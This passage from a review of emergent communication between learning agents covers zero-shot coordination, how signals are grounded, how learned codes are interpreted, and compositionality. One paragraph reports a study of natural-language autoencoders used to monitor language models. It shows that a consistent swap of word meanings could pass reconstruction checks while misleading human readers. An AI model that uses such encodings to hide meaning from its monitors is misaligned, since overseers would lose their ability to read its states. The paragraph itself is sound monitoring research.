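| Attribute lists, new partners | 7.8% | 40.4% |

With the usual training on photographs, accuracy between agents that had never interacted rose at first, then fell as the agents adapted too closely to their neighbours. Separating the receivers prevented this fall, but the agents' messages still differed a good deal. The average similarity between new partners' messages was 0.37, up from 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical, so success was again a poor guide to how much the agents agreed.

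Work by Chaabouni, Michel, Toquebiau and their colleagues supports the conclusion that more agents do not by themselves produce a better or more widely shared code. Michel and Toquebiau and their colleagues also agree that an agent's speaking and listening should be linked, but they differ on how to do it. Michel and colleagues stop receivers from learning from other senders, while Toquebiau and colleagues let receivers learn from everyone and rely on this learning to change how those agents speak.

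### Partners from separate training runs

The new partners in Michel and colleagues' study still belonged to the same population, so a usage could reach them through other agents. Zero-shot coordination is a harder test, because agents that trained separately have to work together without any chance to adapt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several companies building self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The companies may agree on a training method but not on what their cars will do.

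If the codes are arbitrary, a sender and a receiver from different pairs do no better than guessing, however well each pair has trained. Suppose two pairs have each independently learned a perfect code for N equally likely topics with N signals, and every perfect code is equally likely. A signal from one pair's sender is then equally likely to mean any of the N topics to the other pair's receiver, so they succeed with probability 1/N.

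*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports this test for DIAL and three other methods in two cooperative games. Agents trained with different methods performed particularly badly together. The paper's new method helped somewhat, but its results with unfamiliar partners were still far from optimal.

### Remedies for arbitrary codes

Hu, Lerer and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains agents as if a partner might have chosen any equivalent strategy. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. Matching picks earn 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents that train together learn to pick one of the nine 1-point levers, but strangers trained this way match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-play randomly relabels the partner's choices during training wherever the options are interchangeable.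 Only the 0.9 lever is never relabelled, so the agents learn to pick it and score 0.9 with strangers too.

In a plain signalling game, all the signals are interchangeable, so none stands out as the 0.9 lever does. Agents that have not trained together need some difference between signals that they can all recognise. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made some signals take more energy to send than others and some topics more common than others. The best code uses low-energy signals for common topics, and agents can arrive at this code independently.

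The harder task had five topics and 17 signals. One signal had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Agents that trained normally picked one signal from each group, and agents that trained separately usually picked different ones. Other-play taught agents to treat all the signals in a group as synonyms, but a person had to specify which signals were interchangeable. The new method, QED, discovers the interchangeable signals by training many pairs of agents, working out how to translate one pair's code into another's, and using these translations as the relabellings for the next round of training. It repeats these steps until agents that haven't trained together do as well as those that have.

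| Method | With training partner | With stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common topic | 44% | 44% |
| Ordinary training | 95% | 24% |
| Other-play, given the equivalent signals | 93% | 93% |
| QED | 93% | 93% |

After ordinary training, agents paired with partners they had not trained with would have done better by ignoring the signals. QED also needed some signals to take more effort than others and some topics to be more common than others. Its success rate with new partners was 27 per cent when signals took no effort, 20 per cent when topics were equally common, and 20 per cent when both were true.

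Another option is to use signals that resemble what they stand for. In Kim (2026), *Drawing with Strangers*, agents communicate by drawing straight lines, and the receiver picks a matching image from ten. The sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens. Gradients pass back through the drawing to the sender. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and then tested senders with receivers from other groups:

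| Images | Group size | Success within group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Small colour photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Here larger populations brought large gains when agents had many partners in both roles, but much smaller gains when many senders shared one receiver or many receivers shared one sender. In larger groups, the sketches were closer to reference drawings that a program had made purely to resemble the images, and agents whose sketches were closer did better with strangers. The sketches still looked very abstract to humans, though. These agents understood strangers partly because their signals were less arbitrary, so they had less need for a convention in Lewis's sense.

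Language models can also fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave them a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is by switching a light on or leaving it off. The other player then guesses the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees a total of 5, so using the light is worthwhile only if the players are more than 75 per cent likely to interpret it the same way.

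In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually means the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 concluded that it naturally meant the dog. Telling the models that their partner was a copy of themselves didn't help. GPT-5.2 chose to show the animal about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told that it was playing with an identical model. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which is called pooling. More capable models were not reliably better, and two small ones found the safe strategy without help. Agents given a shared set of general principles for coordination consistently took the safe 5 points, which required no convention about the light.

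Designers can also give agents an existing convention in words, so that the agents don't have to form one themselves. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They gave the conventions that human players use to language models that wrote their strategies as computer programs. When paired with an unfamiliar Hanabi-playing program, these agents did better than earlier methods.

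## What do the learned signals refer to?

Agents that share a convention use their signals in the same way, but this doesn't show what the signals refer to. Researchers call the relation between a signal and what it refers to the signal's grounding. Feedback on success does little to determine grounding, because the agents earn the same reward for picking the right object whichever of its distinguishing features the signal refers to.

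### A red square and a blue circle

Suppose every scene contains a bright red square and a dim blue circle. The sender uses signal a for the square and b for the circle, and the receiver always picks the right object. Signal a could then mean "red", "square" or "brighter than the other one". All three meanings lead to the same choices and therefore the same reward. The sender could even be responding to the colour while the receiver responds to the shape.

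New scenes can separate the three meanings. This is what the receiver would pick on signal a:

| New scene | If a means "red" | If a means "square" | If a means "brighter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright red circle, dim blue square | the circle | the square | the circle |
| Dim red circle, bright blue circle | the red circle | no match | the blue circle |
| Bright blue circle, dim green triangle | no match | no match | the circle |

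The last scene contains nothing red or square, but "brighter" still works. A signal with a relative meaning can work for objects unlike any the agents encountered in training.

A designer can narrow down the possible meanings by choosing the distractors, the objects that the receiver has to reject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that if a distractor differs from the topic in only one detail, the sender has to mention that detail. If the red square often appears next to a blue square, a signal for its shape doesn't help the receiver tell them apart. Denamganaï also argues that a game with one topic per scene can never test whether a signal means "blue" or "blue circle", but a game with several topics can. If the receiver has to pick out a blue circle and a blue square together, a signal that means "blue circle" will miss one of them.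 The argument is correct for a single round, but "never" seems too strong, since an observer could compare rounds and check whether the sender also uses the signal for blue squares.

Reward can also leave two agents with opposite uses of the same signal. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, the sender sees a red or a green light, and the receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees what the receiver did, and neither agent knows in advance which act suits which light. The agents swap roles and keep separate tallies for sending and receiving. Suppose that opening the switch is right for red. The agents can then end up like this:

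| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On hearing a | On hearing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | closes | opens |
| Agent 2 | b | a | opens | closes |

Two agents can succeed in every round even if each would respond to its own signal with the wrong act. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward in all 1,000 runs. In about 40 per cent of the runs, the receiver always did what the sender would have done on hearing the signal, and in another 40 per cent it never did. The problem became apparent when a third agent joined, because one partner used a signal for red and the other used the same signal for green. Even after another 10,000 rounds, these groups averaged only 80 per cent of the maximum reward. The agents were simple table-based learners, but the reward would have given a neural network no more information.

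### Photographs and random noise

Photographs have many more features than coloured shapes, so agents can tell two photographs apart in many more ways. The same uncertainty applies to the symbols that Toquebiau and colleagues found for bundles of facial features.

An early experiment with photographs seemed to show that agents learn something like concepts. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used pictures of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, both agents saw the same two pictures, showing different kinds of object, and the sender sent one symbol. The agents shared no weights and learned only from feedback on whether they had succeeded. They received each picture as a list of numbers produced by a network already trained to recognise objects.

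The agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them, then compared these groups with 20 ordinary categories, such as weapons and mammals. Their measure, purity, is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. A sender designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used 38 of its 100 symbols, with a purity of 41 per cent, 23 points above chance. A more generic sender used only two symbols, with a purity of 19 per cent, 15 points above chance. Lazaridou and colleagues thought these two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things.

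But a fixed division of this kind can't explain the success rate. Even if exactly half the objects were living, two random objects would be on the same side of the division half the time. The receiver would then have to guess, so the agents would succeed only 75 per cent of the time overall. To reach 99 per cent with two symbols, the sender must have taken the other picture into account. Symbols for "more" and "less" of some measurable quantity would work for almost any pair of pictures.

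Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found good evidence of such comparisons. They repeated the game with the feature-by-feature sender, and also repeated a variant in which the two agents saw different pictures of the same kinds of object. If the topic was a dog, for example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Lazaridou and colleagues had designed this variant to make the agents communicate about kinds of object instead of details of a particular picture. Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise:

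| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The agents had never trained on noise, and noise contains no cats or apples, so their signals must have worked without any concept of an object. In another test, the sender saw 1,000 pairs of noise inputs twice, with a different member of the pair as the topic each time. Its preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of the pairs. A sender that named the topic would have changed symbols less often, because it would sometimes have given both members the same name.

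The agents' internal representations had also moved away from ordinary categories, while becoming almost the same as each other. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's network, in the receiver's network and in the original input. The two agents' similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender. Pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 in the sender.

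Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information. This conclusion goes a little beyond what the noise test shows. The test shows that the signals can work without such information, but in the original study the symbols matched ordinary categories better than chance. Perhaps the low-level features the agents compared are related to what a picture shows. Training on different pictures also had some of the intended effect, raising success on new pictures of the same kinds from 72 to 83 per cent and lowering it on noise. But this variant was much harder to learn, and only 19 of 100 runs reached 80 per cent success, compared with 96 of 100 in the original game.

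Adding more distractors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) notes that agents could win such games with hash codes, which are short codes computed from low-level details. These codes tell images apart without describing them, and they could work even in Havrylov and Titov's game with 128 images.

### Discrimination and reconstruction

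A limited set of messages has to cover a larger set of inputs, so one way to study what a message means is to look at what its inputs have in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, call a code semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than two random inputs overall. They measure likeness by squared distance, which makes the condition

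average over messages of Var(X | m) < Var(X)

Here X is the input, m is the message, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

They compared two objectives, discrimination and reconstruction. Discrimination is the usual referential game. In reconstruction, the receiver has no candidates and must produce a copy of the input. The loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original.

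For example, suppose four equally common lamps have brightness 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the sender has two messages. The discrimination game has one distractor, drawn at random from the same four lamps.

| Lamps that share a message | Success at discrimination | Average error of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 9 and 10 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 and 10; 2 and 9 | 75% | 16.25 |
| All four | 50% | 16.25 |

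The first code separates dim lamps from bright ones. The second is semantically inconsistent, because its messages don't indicate how bright a lamp is likely to be. It is just as good for discrimination, though. Under either code, the distractor has the same message as the topic half the time, and then the receiver has to guess.

The general argument takes three steps:

1. A receiver that knows the code can rule out every candidate with a different message. If k distractors have the same message as the topic, the best it can do is give each remaining candidate a probability of 1/(1 + k), so its loss is log(1 + k).
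2. With d candidates drawn independently, each of the d − 1 distractors has message m with probability P(m). The average loss is therefore Σ P(m) E[log(1 + k)], where k is the number of matches in d − 1 independent draws.
3. This formula depends only on how often the sender uses each message. The loss is as low as possible when the sender uses all its messages equally often, even if it assigned them to inputs at random.

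In reconstruction, the receiver's best guess is the mean of the inputs that share the message. It would guess 1.5 or 9.5 in the first code, and 5.5 for both messages in the second. The average error is Σ P(m) Var(X | m), which is the left-hand side of the definition above. Minimising this error therefore means grouping similar inputs together. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code is semantically consistent if the receiver can learn any function and the sender has at least one consistent code available.

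The proof requires a loss that measures distance. Rita and colleagues mainly used a version of the game in which the loss depends on the probability the receiver assigned to the exact object, so a guess that is nearly right can produce as large a loss as one that is far off. Ben Zion and colleagues treat this version as a form of discrimination, although it is called "reconstruction".

They also trained neural agents on pictures of coloured shapes and on handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and there were 40 distractors. The last column compares the variance among inputs that share a message to what it would have been if the same messages had been assigned to inputs at random.

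| Pictures | Objective | Right image out of 41 | Variance within a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 31.6% | 48% lower than random |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62.0% | 18% lower |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88.0% | 64% lower |
| Digits | Discrimination | 78.8% | 31% lower |

Reconstruction led to much more consistent codes, as the theory predicts. On the digits, its messages also identified the digit almost perfectly, although the agents had no labels. But the discrimination codes were far from random. The theory shows only that an optimal code can be arbitrary, and neural networks probably don't learn the most arbitrary ones because they tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. On the shapes, greater consistency came with lower accuracy, and the reconstruction agents found the right image only half as often as the discrimination agents.

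Reconstruction doesn't determine what a signal refers to, either. If the world contains only red squares and blue circles, perfect reconstruction doesn't show whether the signal means "red" or "square". When features do vary separately, a short message will encode whichever ones contribute most to the distance between the original and the reconstruction. If that distance is measured on raw pixels, the message could encode where an object is instead of what it is. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance reflects meaning, and suggest measuring distance with a pretrained network instead.

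### Training the sender to describe what it sees

The sender can also learn by reconstruction without a receiver. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021), each agent compresses its view into a discrete message and trains its own decoder to recover the view's features from the message. The encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. The agent broadcasts the message, and the other agents learn from reward how to act on it. The agents don't share gradients or weights.

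Lin and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph of one of ten kinds of thing and have to name what the other sees. In the second, two agents have to open a red door and then a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal.

| Training of the sender | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Search (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169.0 |
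| Reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 184.8 |
| Reward plus Eccles and colleagues' added terms | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoding | 0.35 | 0.98 | 103.5 |

The highest possible reward was 1, and fewer steps were better. Autoencoding helps because it makes the sender's messages informative before anyone understands them, so the receiver can learn from a reliable source. This avoids the joint exploration problem. When Lin and colleagues also trained the sender on reward, results got worse in the first two tasks and stayed about the same in the third.

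Adding autoencoding to reward links the message to the sender's observation in a way that doesn't depend on the receiver. Agents can still use different symbols for the same thing, so autoencoding doesn't give them a shared convention. The sender also reports whatever it sees, whether or not it matters, and Lin and colleagues warn that the method may fail when agents need to be more selective. This is a small problem in a grid where an agent sees nine cells at a time, but on a busy street, a short message could mostly describe the buildings and leave out the oncoming car.

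The evidence from richer environments is limited. The reward of 0.35 with photographs is well above that of the other methods but far from 1. Ochiai and colleagues' agents got better results with a wider range of photographs, but they started with pretrained image networks, which already group pictures by what they show. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that experiments with fixed, pretrained features can show how signals relate to those features, but not how communication relates to perception of the image itself.

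A more direct method is to teach the sender some names. Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender spend half its training labelling pictures with 100 ordinary words, using the same part of its network that processed pictures in the game. Purity rose to 70 per cent. When the topic was one of the labelled kinds, the sender used the matching symbol 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. In a follow-up with new pictures, most of which showed none of the labelled kinds, people who saw the sender's word picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time. For example, the sender chose "dolphin" for a stretch of sea. This improves on reward alone, but the grounding comes from human labels, so the agents are partly learning an existing convention.

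Denamganaï's 2026 study tests reconstruction on much richer inputs, the internal states of language models. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes such a state in English and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Denamganaï proves that the quality of the reconstruction can't show whether the words have their usual meanings. If the first network swapped "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere and the second swapped them back, every reconstruction would be the same, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader. Semantic consistency wouldn't reveal the swap either, because the same inputs would still share a message.

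Denamganaï tested what the descriptions convey by having a language model read each one and pick the true account of the conversation that the monitored model was processing from a set that also held eight false accounts, which changed one or two details. On a scale where 0 per cent is the accuracy of a reader given an unrelated description and 100 per cent is perfect accuracy, readers scored 12 per cent for one monitored model and about 25 per cent for the other. Readers given the conversation itself scored 92 to 100 per cent. When the false accounts came from other conversations, scores for the first model rose to between 58 and 74 per cent. The descriptions therefore identified the general subject but lost most of the details. Denamganaï conjectures that the details were lost because training never required a description to rule out a similar but false account. This explanation fits the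 effect of distractors in simpler games.

### Does a signal that only coordinates behaviour have a meaning?

On one view, these signals have meaning because they carry information. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, explains that Skyrms defines a signal's content as a list of how many bits of information it carries about each state. With four equally likely states and a perfect code, the signal for state 1 has the content (2, −∞, −∞, −∞), where −∞ marks a state that the signal rules out. Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of possible situations, and in Skyrms's list, the states that the signal doesn't rule out form such a set. On this view, even the signals about random noise have content, although people have no word for it.

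This approach can also distinguish statements from orders, which the payoffs in Lewis's game do not. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe Lewis's proposal that the difference depends on who has more discretion. The lanterns are a statement if Paul Revere decides how to respond to them, and an order if the sexton decides what should happen and Revere does it.

In the tradition that Planer and Godfrey-Smith associate with the philosopher Paul Grice, meaning comes from what a sender is trying to communicate, so coordination alone isn't enough for it. A network that has only become more likely to produce rewarded signals isn't obviously trying to communicate anything, so its signals would be more like a thermometer's reading than a remark about the weather.

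Skyrms's account also has trouble with mistakes, an objection that LaCroix credits to Jonathan Birch. Suppose two states are equally likely. The sender always sends signal a in state 1, but also sends it by mistake one time in ten in state 2. The probability of state 1 given the signal is 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91, and the content is about (0.86, −2.46). Since the signal no longer rules out state 2, it isn't false when the sender uses it there. Most people would say that the signal means state 1 and that the sender got it wrong.

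When the states are distinct and training covers all of them, a signal can be taken to mean whatever it was rewarded for, and using it in any other state is an error. But in the scenes with a red square and a blue circle, the agents earned rewards for a signal that fitted "red" and "square" equally well. If the sender later uses that signal for a red circle, nothing in its training determines whether it has made a mistake.

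## Can people interpret the learned signals?

People can often work out part of what a learned code conveys, especially when the agents' world is small and its contents are labeled. It is harder to show that the receiver uses the signals the way a human reader thinks it does. Many studies check only which signals occur in which situations, and this can be misleading.

### Reading CommNet's messages

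Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried to interpret the messages that CommNet's cars exchange at the traffic junction. They recorded each car's hidden state and its message vector, which is the hidden state multiplied by the weights C, then reduced both to two dimensions and plotted them. The hidden states varied widely, but the message vectors fell into clusters, and most were close to zero. The cars apparently shared little of their information. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the cars share one channel, where messages would be unintelligible if every car sent one at once.

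To find out what three of the clusters meant, the researchers ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded the message vectors and the cars' locations whenever one of them braked. The vectors in each cluster consistently came from a car at one location, or in one case a pair of locations. The other car tended to brake where stopping would prevent a collision. In the full simulation, each of the four approaches had one location where the messages were strongest, and cars from the left never gave way to the others.

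The only evidence for translating these vectors as "I'm here, so stop" is a correlation in a world of two cars on a few fixed routes. The recordings cover only moments when a car braked, so they can't show how often a car sent the same vector and the other drove on. The near-zero vectors may also be informative. If a car at a certain location always sends a strong signal, a near-zero vector shows that the location is empty.

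An intervention would test the translation more directly. A researcher could pause the simulation just before a car brakes, replace the incoming message with a near-zero one, and leave everything else unchanged. If the car then drove on, the message must have made it brake. Sending the original message when no other car was present would show whether the message alone is enough to make the car brake.

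*TarMAC* (2018), a later system for the same task, gives each message an attention weight. On the hard version, cars gave most weight to messages from cars between the first and second junctions. These weights show which messages the receivers drew on, but not what they would have done if those messages had been different.

### Does the receiver listen?

In a referential game, agents can't succeed without a code, so success is good evidence that they are communicating. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that in more complex environments, where communication only helps with some other task, researchers first have to check whether the agents use their signals at all.

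Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split this question into positive signalling by the sender and positive listening by the receiver. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does. Eccles and colleagues later encouraged both behaviours in training.

Suppose a sender transmits a and b equally often, and the receiver either brakes or drives on. Here are three possible receivers:

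| Receiver | Braking rate after a, minus rate after b | Change in braking when only the signal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes on a and drives on b | 100 points | 100 points |
| Does this by day and the opposite at night | 0 | 100 points |
| Ignores the signals and brakes at red lights, when the sender happens to send a | 100 points | 0 |

The middle column comes from watching the agents, and it is wrong about two of the three receivers. The second receiver seems to ignore the signal because its responses by day and at night cancel out. The third seems to respond to the signal but is responding to the light. The last column comes from an intervention that keeps the receiver's situation fixed, gives it each signal in turn, and compares what it does. The evidence about CommNet's clusters comes from observation, like the middle column.

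Lowe and colleagues found a real case of signalling without listening. Two agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, exchanged messages, and then chose their actions at the same time. The payoffs were random and changed every round, and the agents learned by REINFORCE. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. These figures measure how much information an agent's original message carried about its own action:

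| Version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents' messages indicated their actions just as clearly when no other agent could receive them. In the first three versions, the same network layers fed both the action output and the message output. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output reflected the sorting. With separate networks, the link between messages and actions almost disappeared.

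Lowe and colleagues also carried out the intervention, giving the receiver every possible message in each of 1,000 test games and measuring the effect on its action probabilities. In 89 per cent of the games with two actions, and nearly all of those with eight, the measured effect was within 2 per cent of its lowest possible value. The messages were of little use to the receivers, which could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

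Blanking out the messages after training is a less reliable test because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. In CommNet, a near-zero message would be a fair replacement because the cars receive such messages all the time.

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier trained to guess an agent's situation from its symbols was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance and 100 per cent for a code designed by people. The paper interprets this as a sign that the learned code is opaque, but the symbols may also have described something other than the categories the classifier had to guess. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), the messages for steering a vehicle carried about equal amounts of information on where the goal was and which way to turn, and a little about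 distance and time. Interpreting each message as only a description or only an order would therefore miss about half of this information. Neither result shows how the receiver uses the information.

### Codes built from parts

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Such a code is much easier to write down, because a dictionary for 100 colours and 100 shapes needs 200 entries instead of 10,000.

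Researchers usually measure compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in messages. Consider two codes for four meanings:

| Meaning | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | ac | ac |
| Red circle | ad | bd |
| Blue square | bc | bc |
| Blue circle | bd | ad |

In code 1, the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape. Code 2 swaps the messages for the two circles. Now count how many attributes differ between each pair of meanings, and how many symbols differ between their messages:

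| Pair | Attributes | Symbols, code 1 | Symbols, code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For code 1, the columns match exactly, so the topographic similarity is 1. For code 2, each column has a mean of 4/3. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5.

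That score misses a regularity in code 2, whose second symbol always gives the shape. Only the first symbol's meaning varies: a means red for squares and blue for circles. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure that can detect this regularity, called positional disentanglement. For each position in the message, it finds the two attributes that the symbol there gives the most information about, subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger, and divides the difference by the symbol's entropy. The score is the average over positions. Code 1 scores 1, and code 2 scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

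### When do compositional codes appear?

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that agents developed a compositional code only under tight restrictions. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. The other had to identify two of these attributes by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. Both agents learned from reward, and in every version of the task they identified the required attributes of the training objects perfectly.

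When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as an arbitrary code for the object. The pair named both attributes correctly for only 25.6 per cent of new objects. With three question symbols, one for each attribute, and 12 answer symbols, one for each value, the code was still not compositional, because the second answer had no meaning without the first.

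Kottur and colleagues then cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. Each question had a fixed meaning, such as Y for "what shape?", and the answers were consistent. Symbol 1 meant "blue" in reply to a question about colour and "triangle" in reply to one about shape. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller vocabulary or the missing memory mattered more.

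Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents can often describe new objects without a compositional code. Their sender described combinations of two to four attributes, each with up to 100 values, and the receiver had to reproduce them. Agents handled new combinations almost perfectly when the set of possible combinations was large enough. Success on new combinations correlated significantly with any of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 set-ups. In one set-up, codes that succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Chaabouni and colleagues caution that failures in small worlds, such as Kottur and colleagues' 64 objects, may not carry over to larger ones.

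Of the codes with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 per cent reached at least 80 per cent success on new combinations, compared with only 11 per cent of the codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5. A high topographic similarity is therefore weak evidence that a code will work for new combinations.

Chaabouni and colleagues looked closely at one successful code with three-symbol messages about two attributes. They kept some positions intact, shuffled the others between messages, and checked what the receiver still understood:

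| Positions kept intact | First attribute right | Second attribute right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% |

The third symbol mostly encodes the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly encodes the second attribute. Each leaves some values ambiguous, and the first symbol resolves the ambiguity for both. The first symbol looks like noise on its own, so someone who read the code one position at a time would probably have dismissed it. This test is also an intervention, so it shows what the receiver relies on.

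One clear advantage of compositional codes was that new receivers learned them faster. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers like the original ones and 0.35 for a different type of network. But this advantage may depend on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) reports experiments in which non-compositional codes were at least as easy to learn as compositional ones.

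### Does the receiver understand the parts?

Even if a sender's code is compositional, the receiver may treat every message as a single unit. LaCroix argues that this happens in standard signalling games. Freeborn illustrates the argument with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the garment and another reports the colour. The receiver is an urn learner with a separate urn for each pair of words, and it has learned all four pairs perfectly.

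Now the second sender starts saying "rouge" instead of "red". The receiver has no urn for the pair "dress, rouge", so it has to start a new one and guess among all four outfits. Someone who understood the parts would still know from "dress" that the professor was wearing a dress, but the receiver can't use that word on its own.

Before the change, every message carried 2 bits. Afterwards, half the messages contain "rouge". If the messages with "rouge" carry no information, the average falls to 1 bit. If "dress" and "suit" had kept their meanings, they would still carry 1 bit each, and the average would be 1.5 bits. LaCroix concludes that a compositional sender isn't enough, and that changing the learning rule won't help unless the structure of the game also changes.

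Freeborn agrees about the standard receiver but changes what the receiver stores. His "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each word. After a success with "red dress", it adds a ball for that outfit to both the "red" and "dress" urns. If it pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would be right only half the time, since each urn also contains balls for another outfit. Freeborn therefore adds a softmax that strongly favours the outfit with the most support. In simulations, this receiver loses only about half a bit when "rouge" replaces "red".

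Freeborn's "generalist" receiver keeps urns for single words and for combinations. It also loses about half a bit, but only if it assumes that an unknown word doesn't affect what the other word means. Without this assumption, it loses nearly a full bit. Freeborn accepts that his receivers still choose their act based on the whole message, but he argues that what matters is whether they can use one part when they don't understand the other.

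As he points out, the minimalist receiver is a very simple neural network. LaCroix's objection therefore doesn't automatically apply to neural agents, but it does mean that researchers need to test the receiver separately. Chaabouni and colleagues tested theirs in a shuffling experiment, and it still got 89 per cent of one attribute's values right when only one of the three symbols was intact.

### Translating signals into English

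Translators usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for a code that two networks have just invented. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, match messages by the beliefs they would produce in a listener. The method works like this:

1. Record agents playing a game with each other, and people playing the same game with each other.
2. Estimate how likely each agent message and each human phrase is in every situation.
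3. Use Bayes' rule to work out what a listener should believe about the speaker's situation after a given message.
4. Translate each message as the phrase that produces the most similar beliefs, averaged over the contexts in which it might occur.

Suppose an agent's message makes it 90 per cent likely that a car is on the north road and 10 per cent likely that it is on the south road. The phrase "on the north road" would give probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent, and "driving" would give 50 and 50. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the message's probabilities is 0.02 for the first phrase and 0.37 for the second, so the method chooses the first. A method that picked the phrase people use most often in the same situations might choose "driving", which is always true but doesn't indicate which road the car is on.

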